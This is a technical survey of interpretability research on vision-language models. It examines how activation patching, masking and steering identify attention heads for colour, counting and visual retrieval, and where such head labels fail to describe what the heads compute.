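The type of corruption also matters. If the corrupted image shows a green apple, copying a head's output from it into the clean run can make the model answer "green", which is much better evidence that the head carries the colour than only making "red" less likely. If the corrupted image is only noise, the patch can disrupt the original answer but can't produce a meaningful alternative.

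### Noise as the corrupted input

In early work, *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) introduced a patching tool for BLIP. This model has an image encoder, a question encoder that reads the image through cross-attention, and a decoder that generates the answer. The team multiplied the vectors of all 577 image patches by random noise, then restored the vector of one word in one layer at a time. The tool works on layers and tokens, not single heads.

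They tested it on colour questions, which BLIP answered with 80.23% accuracy. Its accuracy was 26.30% on location questions and 3.27% on counting questions. The counting score was low partly because BLIP wrote numbers as digits while the dataset spelled them out.

Palit and colleagues calculated recovery from the probability of the correct answer instead of a logit difference, which can change the score considerably. If "red" and "green" were the only possible answers, logit differences of 4, −2 and 1 would give "red" probabilities of 0.98, 0.12 and 0.73, and the recovery would be 0.71 instead of 0.5.

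Average recovery fell as the noise became stronger, and was negative at some strengths. The researchers chose a middle value, at which patching was neither trivial nor impossible. In the question encoder, only restoring the last of the 12 layers had much effect. In the decoder, the last three layers mattered most.

BLIP may not use the image until the end, or, as the researchers also considered, its last layers may override the earlier ones. BLIP's design makes the second explanation plausible. If we repair a word's vector in an early layer, every later layer of the question encoder reads the noisy image again and can undo the repair, which can't happen to a repair in the last layer.

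### Matched images

*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) replaced the noise with real photographs. They argued that noise creates inputs unlike anything in the model's training data, so the results may not describe its normal behaviour. They used pairs of photographs from three datasets. The two photographs in a pair differed in one labelled property, for example a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. Each question offered two options, such as "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" They corrupted the text separately, by replacing both options with wrong ones.

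In BLIP, only the last feed-forward layer appeared important when the image was corrupted with noise, but early and middle layers also had large effects when it was swapped for a matched image. Later layers receive information from the wrong image in both cases, so this can't by itself explain the difference, although noise may cancel the effect of a restored activation more thoroughly than a different photograph does. Photographs with matching labels can still differ in background, lighting and pose, but pairs made with an image generator gave similar results, which offers some reassurance that these differences weren't responsible.

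The researchers then patched individual heads and looked for "universal" ones, whose effect was at least two standard deviations above average in every task. They found three among BLIP's cross-attention heads and named their functions after viewing maps of attention:

| Head (layer-head) | Important when the researchers corrupt | Function | Attention pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-0 | image or text | object detection | on the object that the word names |
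| 5-3 | image | object suppression | away from that object |
| 0-11 | text | outlier suppression | spread out, away from a few uninformative patches that attract heavy attention in most heads |

For "anger", head 3-0 attended to the mouth, so it can link a word to a region that doesn't contain a nameable object. Head 5-3 suppressed outliers instead of objects when the images were faces, so its label depends on the dataset.

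The patching results show that these heads affect the answer. The heads' functional names have weaker support because they describe attention patterns. A head that attends away from a puppy doesn't necessarily lower the score of "puppy". To show that kind of suppression, we would need to examine what the head adds to the answer.

Golovanevsky and colleagues also concluded that LLaVA's self-attention heads suppress outliers but don't connect words to the relevant parts of the image. They based this on seven heads that mattered under both kinds of corruption. Another 12 heads on their list mattered only when they corrupted the image, and these seem more likely to locate objects.

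### Editing one property at a time

In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) edited photographs to get closer pairs. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B, two open-weight models from 2023, using 12,647 yes/no questions from GQA. The questions cover attributes (material and colour), objects (animals, vehicles and indoor items) and relations (actions and spatial relations).

GPT-4o changed one element of the question "Is the chair made of wood?" to produce "Is the chair made of metal?" A segmentation model then outlined the chair, and an image editor changed only that region to match the new question. The researchers checked the edits by hand and discarded about 10%.

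For the colour questions, the average cosine similarity between the image features before and after editing was 0.92, compared with 0.69 when a diffusion model redrew the whole picture. The edits were therefore small, but they may have changed more than the intended property, since any small change would score highly.

They kept a pair for patching only if the model answered correctly on the original image and differently on the edited one. They then restored vectors from the original run, layer by layer, and measured the rise in the logit of the original answer. The model combined information about objects with the question in roughly layers 5 to 10, and information about attributes and relations in roughly layers 9 to 15. They didn't divide the rise by the gap between the original and edited runs, so comparing timing across categories is safer than comparing effect sizes.

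In LLaVA, attention at the last token had its largest effect in layer 16, and the feed-forward networks had theirs in layer 18. The important attention layers decoded into cue words such as "hold", "woman" and "ski", while the feed-forward layers decoded into "yes" or "no". So a head can affect the answer to a yes/no question by supplying a relevant detail, without directly favouring either answer.

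### Heads that help and heads that hurt

Wang and colleagues judged that patching took too much computation to use for finding individual heads, so they masked one head at a time on the original images rather than the edited ones. "Positive" heads are those whose removal most lowers the probability of the right answer on questions the model gets right, and "negative" heads are those whose removal most raises it on questions the model gets wrong. They listed the top ten of each kind for all seven categories.

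Masking replaced a head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer. This choice is questionable because each head has its own slice of the output projection, so the same entry can mean different things in two heads' vectors. The average may therefore act as an arbitrary signal instead of a neutral one.

We can count the overlaps from the published lists for LLaVA:

| Categories | Positive heads in both lists | Negative heads in both lists |
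|---|---|---|
| Animal and vehicle | 6 | 6 |
| Colour and material | 3 | 3 |
| Action and spatial relation | 2 | 4 |
| Material and animal | 0 | 3 |
| Material and spatial relation | 1 | 4 |
| Animal and spatial relation | 0 | 3 |
| Average of all pairs within a level | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| Average of all pairs across levels | 0.8 | 3.6 |

Two sets of ten heads picked at random from LLaVA's 1,024 would share about 0.1 heads on average. The positive heads therefore support the researchers' claim that attributes, objects and relations depend on partly different heads, and that related categories share some of them. Spatial relations are the most distinct, sharing no positive heads with colour or any of the object categories.

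Most of the overlap among negative heads comes from three heads that appear in every list: head 11 in each of the last three layers. Heads that hurt performance equally on materials, animals and actions probably have little to do with any of these. All the questions have yes/no answers, so the three heads may instead affect how readily the model answers "yes", or how confident it is.

The researchers describe positive and negative heads as mutually exclusive, but their lists contain exceptions. In LLaVA, head 11 in layer 0 is positive for colour and all three object categories but negative for actions and spatial relations. Head 29 in layer 11 is positive for colour and negative for material. In InstructBLIP, four heads are on both the positive and negative lists for colour. A head that strengthens whichever answer the model is about to give would behave this way, because it would help when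 that answer is right and hurt when it is wrong.

The results also depend heavily on the method. Golovanevsky and colleagues studied the same version of LLaVA and listed 21 universal heads, none of which is among the 50 heads that are positive for at least one category in *V-SEAM*. The studies used different questions and interventions, so both lists could be right, but "important head" means something different in each.

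### Rescaling the heads

Wang and colleagues then tried to improve the models by changing the strength of these heads. For each head, they converted the size of its effect into a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. They multiplied the outputs of positive heads by $1 + \lambda$ and those of negative heads by $1 - \lambda$. The strongest positive head is therefore doubled, the strongest negative head disappears, and the weakest on each list stays the same. (The formula doesn't settle what happens to a head on both lists.) These are the accuracies for LLaVA:

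| Category | Original | Ten positive heads removed | Ten negative heads removed | Ten random heads removed | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 76.13% | 74.40% | 79.73% | 76.00% | 80.27% |
| Material | 78.84% | 75.62% | 83.77% | 78.92% | 85.31% |
| Animal | 96.45% | 95.33% | 97.01% | 96.36% | 97.10% |
| Vehicle | 90.29% | 89.20% | 92.70% | 90.11% | 92.87% |
| Indoor | 83.80% | 79.64% | 88.58% | 83.13% | 89.77% |
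| Action | 88.21% | 86.44% | 92.89% | 88.08% | 93.29% |
| Spatial relation | 77.85% | 73.18% | 85.33% | 77.79% | 88.92% |

Rescaling raises accuracy by an average of 5.1 points across the seven categories. Removing the negative heads alone raises it by 4.1 points, so most of the improvement doesn't require strengthening the positive heads. For InstructBLIP, the gains are 4.9 and 4.1 points.

These tests used the same questions as the search for heads, which inflates the gains. When the researchers found the heads using a random 10% of the data and tested on all of it, LLaVA's average over the three levels rose by 2.7 points, compared with 5.5 when they used all the data for both steps. When they used 20% to find the heads, the gain was 4.9 points. Overfitting to particular questions therefore explains only a small part of the improvement.

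On new datasets the gains are smaller. With the heads found on GQA, LLaVA's accuracy on POPE's three subsets rose by 0.8 to 1.8 points. Part of this gain may come from the model answering "yes" more often. On the subset about common objects, the share of present objects that the model recognised rose from 76.7% to 79.8%. If "yes" is the right answer to half of the questions, the published accuracy implies that the model also wrongly reported absent objects more often, 6.6% of the time instead of 5.1%.

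Rescaling also improved accuracy on open-ended questions from COCO-QA, by 1.1 to 3.0 points across the two models, so a bias toward "yes" can't explain all of the improvement. It is less clear whether the benefit is specific to a category, because the published tests don't remove the heads for one category and measure accuracy on another.

### Colour questions in text and images

You also can't tell from a category label whether a head is visual. To find out, Yu and Ananiadou compared LLaVA's answers about photographs of animals with answers to the same questions about sentences such as "dog is brown".

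For photographs, Yu and Ananiadou decoded vectors into words at the 20 positions in the input that contributed most to the answer:

| What they measured | Correct word | Random word of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Animal, in the vectors entering the head | 0.318 | 0.0004 |
| Colour, in what the head passes on | 0.719 | 0.017 |

The scores are mean reciprocal ranks (at most 1). The two rows suggest that the animal named in the question determines where the head attends, and that the head then passes on the colour from that location. When the researchers replaced the animal in the question with a different one, total attention to these positions fell from 0.807 to 0.564, as this account predicts. Attention remained fairly high, so the match with the named animal isn't the only reason the heads attend there.

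These results are evidence that LLaVA's heads connect questions to parts of the image. The correct colour ranked near the top, but its log probability was only 0.09 higher than that of a random colour, compared with 2.56 in the text version, which shows why rankings should be reported with effect sizes. Each patch's contribution may be small because the head spreads its attention over many patches.

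Before the first layer of the language model, CLIP and the projection matrix have already put the colour in a form close to the word for it, so the heads don't have to identify it from scratch. At that point, the vectors at the important image positions ranked the correct colour at 0.455 and a random colour at 0.013.

The clearest reason to revise the label "visual colour head" comes from comparing the ten most important heads in each setting. Vicuna and LLaVA shared eight of them when both answered questions about text. Eight of LLaVA's top ten heads for text were also in its top ten for photographs. Vicuna was never trained on images, so these heads probably learned to retrieve a property of a named thing from text, and LLaVA reused them for images. "Retrieves the colour of the named animal" would describe them better.

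The one notable difference was in head 6 of layer 19, which accounted for 6.2% of total importance in LLaVA's text answers and 19.4% in its visual answers. The model seems to use this head for both text and images but rely on it more for images.

The researchers also asked "What is the animal in this picture?" and found that 0.74 of the attention went to the animal. They describe the mechanism as similar. Directly comparing the top heads for the two questions would show whether the heads retrieve colours in particular or whatever property the question is about.

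### From dots to a number

*Counting Circuits* uses patching to follow a count through Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The image pairs are very simple. For example, one image might show three black dots on a white background, and the other the same dots plus two more. The researchers copied vectors from the five-dot run into the three-dot run and recorded how often the answer changed from three to five. This is the damaging direction, but because both images have a valid count, a successful patch transfers a specific number.

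Replacing the vectors of the image tokens reliably changed the answer up to about layer 15. Their influence then dropped sharply, while the influence of the last token before the answer rose and peaked at layer 23. Replacing the words of the question had almost no effect. The count seems to pass directly from the image to the position where the model writes its answer, mostly between layers 15 and 22.

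The researchers next patched individual heads on 100 pairs. Only 43 of the 784 heads, or 5.5%, had an importance above 0.05, measured by the change in the logit difference. To examine what these heads pass on, they used HeadLens, a method that sends a head's output through its own slice of the output projection, corrects for differences between layers with a learned linear map, and then decodes it into words. A selection of the 20 most important heads shows how different they are:

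| Head (layer-head) | Importance | Attention to the image | Correct number in the top ten words | Correct number ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26-26 | 0.801 | 3% | 83% | 55% |
| 26-25 | 0.716 | 31% | 92% | 77% |
| 18-10 | 0.521 | 94% | 13% | 3% |
| 16-1 | 0.393 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 22-13 | 0.289 | 54% | 68% | 48% |
| 19-23 | 0.154 | 54% | 30% | 14% |

Counts from 1 to 10 appear in equal proportions, so always listing the same number would be right 10% of the time. Heads 18-10 and 16-1, which the researchers call cross-modal routing heads, read the image but don't pass on a recognisable number. Head 26-26, one of the counting aggregation heads, passes on a recognisable number but doesn't read the image, so it must rely on information that earlier layers have already moved into the text.

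The two groups are less distinct than their names suggest. The main text says routing heads decode into numbers, but the appendix says they don't encode numbers directly. The appendix classifies a head as routing if more than 50% of its attention goes to the image, and as aggregation if its first-place accuracy is above 10%. Heads 22-13 and 19-23 meet both thresholds. They may perform an intermediate step, reading the image and passing on a partly formed count.

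Some of the other labels rest mainly on decoded words. The researchers call head 19 in layer 23 "difficulty-aware" because it decodes to words such as "unnecessary" for a single dot and Chinese words for "difficult" and "impossible" for many dots. These words might reflect an estimate of difficulty, or the head may only associate them with small and large quantities.

Heads 18-10 and 26-26 would get the same category label because both affect counting, but their different roles lead to different predictions about other questions. Head 18-10 might also matter for questions that need other information from the image, while head 26-26 might matter for any question with a numerical answer. The researchers ablated heads on several tasks and compared the 20 most important for each. Counting shared more than a third of its top heads with reasoning-heavy tasks, so many of these heads aren't exclusive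 to counting. Colour questions shared very few with any other task.

They also used the head roles to improve counting. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 8,000 images of dots and polygons raised its accuracy on generated photographs of animals, people and cars from 73.5% to 79.8%. Directing attention toward the objects in selected layers raised it to 82.3%, and sharpening the attention of the counting heads raised it to 84.8%. On three general benchmarks, the total gain was 1.5 points, but about 1.0 of that came from ordinary training, so the interventions based on head roles added only about 0.5.

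Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B showed the same shift in influence from image tokens to the last token before the answer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image tokens lost influence in later layers, but the last token never took over. The model also counted dots correctly only 24% of the time, compared with 76% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the researchers suspect that it never fully developed the necessary heads. Much of the work on labelling heads uses LLaVA-1.5, which is a poor guide to newer models, at least for counting.

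## When does a label fail to describe what a head computes?

Some heads attend in turn to the objects a question mentions, which suggests an obvious label, but the model can answer just as well when these heads no longer attend to the image. Other heads do affect the answer, but they perform only one step of the process their label describes, or perform the process jointly with unlabeled heads.

### Attention sinks

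Heavy attention to the image is weak evidence that a head uses it, partly because of attention sinks. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token has useful information for the head. It often goes to a few tokens that carry little content, such as the first token of the prompt. These tokens are called attention sinks, and the ones among the image tokens are called visual attention sinks.

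In the kitchen photograph, a patch of blank wall could take most of a head's attention but pass on almost nothing.

Attention sinks can't explain why a head attends to the apple when the question is about the apple. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, by Kadir and Sonntag, tests such heads in Qwen3-VL-8B.

### Twelve ways to find visual heads

Kadir and Sonntag started from two published scores. Gandikota and Bau's score for Gaze Heads measures attention from the last token of the prompt to the relevant panel of a comic strip. The score in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measures attention from the words of either the question or the generated answer to an object that the question describes.

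Kadir and Sonntag separated three choices within these scores and tried every combination:

- The question gives a position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or a description ("Find the truck.").
- The attention comes from the last prompt token, the question's words or the answer's words.
- The images are strips of six comic panels or six COCO photographs.

This gave 12 sets of 100 heads. Typically, 84 of the 100 heads stayed in the set when only the images changed, 55 when the question changed, and 49 when the tokens changed. Sets chosen from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 heads. Two researchers could therefore disagree about half of a model's "visual heads" just because they read attention from different tokens.

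### Steering and masking the heads

The first of their two tests, steering, forces a set of heads $S$ to attend to one region. The model sees a grid of four photographs and a multiple-choice question. The Contrastive Evidence-Region Steering score is

$$\text{CERS}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(c \mid S \to c) - P(c \mid S \to d)\big]$$

where $P(c \mid S \to c)$ is the probability of the correct option when the heads attend to its photograph, and $P(c \mid S \to d)$ is the probability of the same option when they attend to the photograph for a wrong one. If these are 0.9 and 0.3, the score is 0.6.

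The second test, masking, blocks the heads' attention to the whole image. The Necessity Contrast Score (NCS) is how much masking lowers the probability of the right answer when the photograph shows it, minus how much masking lowers that probability when the photograph is unrelated. For the set with the highest score, masking lowered the probability from 0.995 to 0.883 when the photograph showed the answer and raised it from 0.217 to 0.230 when the photograph was unrelated. The NCS was therefore 0.112 + 0.013 = 0.125.

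For each set, Kadir and Sonntag drew 20 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. These are the results for the published scores:

| Score used to find the heads | Images | NCS | CERS | Average CERS of random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze Heads | comics | −0.009 | −0.003 | −0.039 |
| Gaze Heads | COCO | −0.002 | 0.159 | 0.092 |
| Retrieval heads, question's words | comics | 0.116 | 0.173 | −0.086 |
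| Retrieval heads, question's words | COCO | 0.126 | 0.148 | 0.147 |
| Retrieval heads, answer's words | comics | 0.030 | 0.078 | 0.173 |
| Retrieval heads, answer's words | COCO | 0.010 | 0.102 | 0.084 |

Masking the heads found with the Gaze Heads score had no measurable effect, but masking those found from the question's words had a clearer effect than masking any of 250 random sets. Calling these heads "necessary" still overstates their role, because the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.88 with them masked.

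Kadir and Sonntag found a similar result on a grid of four photographs, where they compared hiding the target photograph from the heads with hiding another one. The sets of heads found with the Gaze Heads score removed less than 1% of the greatest possible effect, while those found from the question's or answer's words removed 25% to 53%. This suggests that the earlier result didn't arise only because the masking question was too easy to reveal an effect of the Gaze Heads.

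None of the 12 sets steered the model significantly better than its random sets. Individual random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84, so a single one is a poor baseline for steering. Kadir and Sonntag note that Gandikota and Bau, who reported that answers followed the steered panel 83.1% of the time, compared this result with only one random set.

### Was the steering too strong?

The best defence of Gaze Heads is that such strong steering also stops the heads from doing whatever they normally do with text. Following Gandikota and Bau's code, Kadir and Sonntag added 10,000 to the attention scores of the chosen region and subtracted 10,000 from those of the rest of the image. The scores for words stay the same, so after the softmax the words get practically no attention.

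In a pilot with a steering strength of 3, the Gaze Heads from comics scored 0.308, while five random sets averaged −0.134. The sets based on descriptions and on the question's words scored 0.869 and 0.789, also above all their random sets. The Gaze Heads from COCO still did no better than random. The pilot suggests that weaker steering can separate some visual heads from random ones, but five random sets are too few for a firm conclusion, since even a set that outscores all of them has a p-value of 1/6.

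The masking result may also depend on the model. In Qwen3.5-9B, masking the heads found with the Gaze Heads score gave an NCS of 0.223 across eight benchmarks, about the same as masking the other sets of heads.

### Pointing to an image and writing its content

A head can attend to the right image without passing on anything that identifies it. To separate the two, *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* gives a model five or six photographs and asks for the caption of the one that contains, say, a zebra. At the last mention of "zebra", the researchers ranked every head in two ways:

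- A pointer head gives the zebra photograph more attention than any of the others.
- A writer head has an output from which a small trained classifier can pick out the zebra photograph among 1,200.

In all four models (two sizes each of InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL), the best pointer was head 10 in layer 21. It pointed to the right photograph 87% to 92% of the time, compared with 18% by chance. On Visual Haystacks, a benchmark of yes/no questions about one image among several, it found the right image among ten in 79% to 84% of cases. The models answered only 66% to 68% of these questions correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. So this head often finds the right image even when the model gives the wrong answer.

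Only 35 to 47 heads were in the top 100 of both rankings, although unrelated rankings would share about nine. Heads with similar pointing accuracy could pass on very different amounts of information. Among those between 30% and 40%, writing accuracy was about four times as high at the 90th percentile as at the 10th.

The researchers then zeroed heads starting where the question names the object that identifies the image. The table shows the results for another model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, on questions with two images. The figures are percentage-point changes in accuracy relative to zeroing the same number of random heads. The intact model scored 76.1%.

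| Heads zeroed | Pointers that also write | Pointers only | Writers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −12.3 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| 10 | −18.0 | −9.4 | −0.5 |
| 30 | −21.3 | −13.2 | −1.7 |

The 21.3-point loss erases most of the intact model's 26-point lead over guessing. The four main models showed the same order on average. In InternVL3.5-8B, however, removing the heads that only point was sometimes as damaging as removing those that do both.

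The researchers conclude that the models depend mostly on heads that both point and write, but these heads are also better pointers. In the four main models, five to eight of the ten best pointers also write, and the ablation removed the best pointers first. Some of the difference in damage may therefore come from how well the heads point. Comparing heads with equal pointing accuracy would isolate the contribution of writing.

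The random heads are a lenient control because they came from all layers, while the best pointers and writers are concentrated in the middle ones. Removing the heads that only write also did little damage, and these are a somewhat stricter control because many of them are in the same middle layers.

### Finding one step of a process

A label can also be accurate for one step but misleading about the whole process. *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, by Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, studies Qwen3-VL-8B on a simple task. The model sees a strip of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and is asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The prompt ends with "Answer:", so the letter has to come immediately after it.

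They patched between runs with different images and questions, chosen so that each kind of information would lead to a different answer. Suppose the answer in the first run is a D in panel 2. In the second run, the answer is a T in panel 4, and panel 2 contains a K. If a patch from the first run makes the model answer "D" in the second, the patch carried the letter. If the answer becomes "K", the patch carried the location, and the model read the letter in panel 2 of the second image.

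This let the researchers separate several steps:

| Step | Heads | Layers | What they copied | How often the answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bind: match "star" to a panel | 16 | 15–21 | outputs at the word "star" | 85.9% |
| Relay: bring the location to the colon | 16 | mostly 19–23 | values read from earlier tokens | 87.5% |
| Read: fetch the content of the panel | 32 | 19–34 | queries at the colon | 74.0% |
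| Choose the language of the answer | 16 | 19–35 | outputs, from a question in another language | 95.3% |

The last row comes from a separate task with coloured shapes. For binding, reading and choosing the language, patching random heads from the same layers produced the predicted change in at most 0.1% of cases.

Of the 32 reading heads, 23 are among the top 100 published Gaze Heads, compared with about three expected by chance. "Gaze head" is therefore a good label for a head that reads a chosen part of the image, but it doesn't explain how the model chooses that part. When the researchers patched a new location into the binding heads but kept the reading heads' queries unchanged, the model gave its original answer in 98.4% of cases. The reading heads depend on a location that other heads computed earlier.

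The Gaze Heads score measures attention from the last prompt token, so it wasn't designed to find the binding heads, which act earlier, at the word "star". This may also help explain why Kadir and Sonntag found such different heads when they measured attention from the question's words.

Selecting heads by their effect also gave a smaller and more effective set. Copying the queries of the 32 reading heads selected this way moved the answer to the new location in 74.0% of cases, compared with 64.2% for the top 100 published Gaze Heads. Giving the heads the other image's values instead changed the answer to that image's letter in 93.7% of cases for the reading heads and 50.0% for the Gaze Heads.

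When several panels contain a star, the model lists their letters and has to choose which panel comes next. The researchers traced this choice to layers 20 to 25 but found that it was spread over many components. Because there is no small group of heads to label, a catalogue of specialised heads would leave this step out.

The strips are artificial, and the researchers found partly different reading heads when they changed the task from reading letters to naming shapes or drawn objects. Ordinary photographs also provide some evidence. In 83.6% of the lists the model gave when answering questions such as "What animals are in this image?" about COCO images, the reading heads attended more to the object the model would name next than to the one it had just named.

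### When a role doesn't transfer to another prompt

Even a head that passes several causal tests may not perform the computation its label describes. The most direct evidence comes from text-only models, so it applies to VQA only by analogy. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) examined Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on short problems involving arithmetic, comparison, digit properties, dates and clock times.

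Quirke's tests can be followed for clock times in Qwen2.5-7B:

1. *Necessity.* Zeroing five selected heads lowered the log probability of the correct answer by 1.875, which cuts the probability to about 15% of its original value. The largest drop for any other kind of problem was 0.486, which leaves about 62%.
2. *Decodability.* Across the kinds of problem studied in this model, simple classifiers could identify the kind from the outputs of the selected heads with 77% to 91% accuracy.
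3. *Repair.* After zeroing the leading head, restoring its normal output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. Restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired only 6%.
4. *Transfer.* Quirke copied the head's activations from a prompt that asks for a later time into one that asks for an earlier time. If the head carries an instruction to add, the model should now add.

The patch raised the log probability of the first prompt's answer by 1.209, making the answer about 3.4 times as likely. This increase isn't enough to show a successful transfer, because copying activations from a prompt that required the same computation as the second prompt raised the log probability more, by 1.338. The patch carried over general content from the other prompt rather than an instruction to add.

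In other cases, the patch had almost no effect or worked in the wrong direction:

| Model and problem | Head (layer-head) | Damage repaired at the prompt | Change in log probability of the other prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, digits | 0-5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | 8-11 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparison | 6-4 | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | 25-12 | 102% | +0.001 |

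Quirke ran the full set of transfer controls on about eight of the 15 combinations of model and problem, and found no clean transfer in any of them.

The leading head for clock times was unlikely to carry an instruction to add, because it is in the model's first layer and receives only the initial token vectors, before any other head has combined them. It could pass on the word "after", but not the result of earlier processing. The Llama and Mistral heads in higher layers are a better test of whether heads carry a reusable computation.

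The method might also have missed a transferable instruction even if there were one. Quirke checked this with a function vector, an average activation over examples of a task that can make a model perform the task. Adding the vector raised Qwen's success rate from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt didn't specify the task, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. The transfer tests also used prompts with an explicit competing instruction, so their negative results don't rule out a reusable state.

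Heads in a vision-language model can transfer a location. In the strip task, the binding heads' outputs moved a location to a different image and question in 85.9% of cases. It remains to be shown whether a head can transfer the type of question in VQA.

To test a supposed counting head, a researcher could copy its output from "How many cups are there?" into "What color is the apple?" and see whether the model replies with the number of cups. Copying from "What color is the bowl?" would control for the general effects of inserting another question's output. Jiang and colleagues exchanged outputs between functions in CogVision, but they measured only the loss of accuracy, not whether the model switched to the other function.

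A head can fail this test and still have a real role. Failed transfer contradicts the claim that the head stores a reusable instruction for adding times, but it is compatible with the label "clock-time head" if the label means only that the model answers clock-time questions worse without the head.

### One head with several jobs

A head's output is a vector with many entries (128 in Qwen3-VL-8B before the output projection), so the head can pass on different information in different directions. Suppose one direction represents "red" and another represents "three", and a head outputs $(2, 0)$ for colour questions and $(0, 3)$ for counting questions. Researchers could label it a colour head or a counting head if they tested only that kind of question. If they tested both and compared the lengths of the outputs, the head would look selective for counting because its output is longer for those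 questions.

The binding heads in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* have two uses. At the word "star", they match a shape to its panel. When the model writes a list, largely the same heads match the last letter written to the panel it came from, which gives the model its current position in the strip.

To test the second use, the researchers gave the 16 binding heads the keys from an image in which that letter was one panel further to the right. The model then skipped the next matching panel in 84.2% of cases, compared with 0.0% for random heads. The label "shape-matching head" would leave out this use, while "matches a word or letter to its place in the image" covers both uses. So when a head has several jobs, sometimes its label is just too narrow. Feucht and colleagues' text-reading heads, which also read objects, are similar.

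In other cases, a label may describe part of a head more accurately than the whole head. Quirke used singular value decomposition to split the outputs of head 15 in layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the variation they explain. Directions 2 to 5 carried information about ordered choices, such as the largest number or the earlier date. The same directions were active for numbers, letters, dates and times.

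Copying only this part of the output made the other prompt's answer more likely. A stronger intervention, which added the signal at a later layer, raised that answer's log probability by 0.222, making it about 1.25 times as likely. However, it didn't change the model's answer to any of ten questions on which the model was nearly undecided. The directions therefore describe well what this part of the head represents, but there is little evidence that they control which answer the model chooses.

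In Qwen3-VL-8B, attention heads aren't completely separate units, because each group of four shares the same keys and values and so draws on the same information.

### Several heads with one job

Redundancy causes the opposite problem, because an ablation study can miss the role of a head that has a substitute. The letter task in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* shows this with whole routes through the model. The researchers blocked parts of the model from attending to the image and used only questions that it normally answers correctly:

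| Access to the image | Answers that stayed correct |
|---|---|
| Blocked for the 32 reading heads at the colon | 88.2% |
| Also blocked for the tokens between the shape word and the colon | 2.6% |
| Allowed only at the shape word and for the 32 reading heads at the colon | 95.1% |
| Allowed only at the shape word and for 32 random heads at the colon | 4.8% |

The third row shows that the reading heads can provide nearly all the visual information the model needs after it has located the shape. The first row alone would make them seem unimportant because, without them, the model can still use image information gathered at the tokens after the shape word.

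This may explain Kadir and Sonntag's result with Gaze Heads. They used different questions but also found an important route through the question. For the set with the highest NCS, masking the heads only at the question and answer options gave a score of 0.140, at least as high as the score from masking them everywhere, while masking them only at the last token gave 0.000. Gaze Heads may therefore be able to supply the answer without being necessary, because the same information also arrives through the question's words.

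Some steps have no substitute. When the researchers blocked the relay heads from attending to the text, the model kept its answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked random heads.

The number of heads that Kadir and Sonntag masked also mattered. For heads selected by descriptions and the question's words, these are the NCS values:

| Heads masked | Found with comics | Found with COCO |
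|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.036 | 0.015 |
| 60 | 0.041 | 0.029 |
| 100 | 0.116 | 0.126 |
| 140 | 0.204 | 0.092 |

Masking 100 heads has about three to four times the effect of masking 60, although it masks only two thirds more heads. We would expect this if the first 60 heads have substitutes among the next 40. But heads 61 to 100 might also matter more individually, and the COCO score falls again at 140. Masking heads 61 to 100 alone would help distinguish these explanations.

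Useful information can also be spread over many individually unreliable heads. In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, the best writer head was usually worse than the best pointer at finding the right image in Visual Haystacks, but a majority vote among 20 to 30 writer heads was within 4 percentage points of the best result from pointers. Labelling only the best writer would miss most of the heads that carry this information.

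### The case for visual retrieval heads

Labels are better supported when they describe a group of heads and a specific role. For example, *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* reports that removing a group of visual retrieval heads impairs the model's ability to retrieve information from an image. According to Kadir and Sonntag, the paper's control was one set of 20 random heads from outside that group.

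Using a single random set of heads as the baseline is less of a problem for masking than for steering. In Kadir and Sonntag's masking test, the scores of 250 random sets had a standard deviation of only 0.007, so almost any of them would have given a similar baseline. But comparing against random heads doesn't rule out that the selected heads matter for general processing rather than for retrieving anything from the image.

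Kadir and Sonntag's own tests address this possibility for heads found with the version of the score that uses the question's words:

- Masking 100 of these heads gave an NCS of 0.125, while masking 400 random heads gave only 0.025.
- Random heads matched for both layer and attention to the image didn't reproduce the effect.
- Masking the selected heads' attention to the image had practically no effect on questions that the model could answer from text alone.

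The effect was smaller in Qwen3-VL-4B (0.054) and Qwen2-VL-7B (0.029), where it still exceeded the effect of all 20 random sets. Kadir and Sonntag also selected heads in five more models, including Gemma-4 and InternVL3.5, and tested them on eight benchmarks. Every set based on the words of the question or answer had a higher NCS than its random set, but each was compared with only one.

This is good evidence that some groups of heads retrieve visual information the model uses. The evidence is weaker for the version of the score based on the answer's words, which Park, Choi and colleagues reported as their best. On COCO, its heads had an NCS of only 0.010 in the main masking test, although they had a clear effect in the test with four photographs.

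These results don't show that a visual retrieval head is specialized for one type of question. Kadir and Sonntag identified the heads using requests such as "Find the truck." and ran most of their masking tests on object naming. Across the eight benchmarks, the NCS for Qwen3-VL-8B's visual retrieval heads differed most from that for random heads on CountBenchQA, a set of counting questions. That makes counting worth investigating, but the benchmarks also differ in their images and answer options, so counting may not be the cause of the larger difference.
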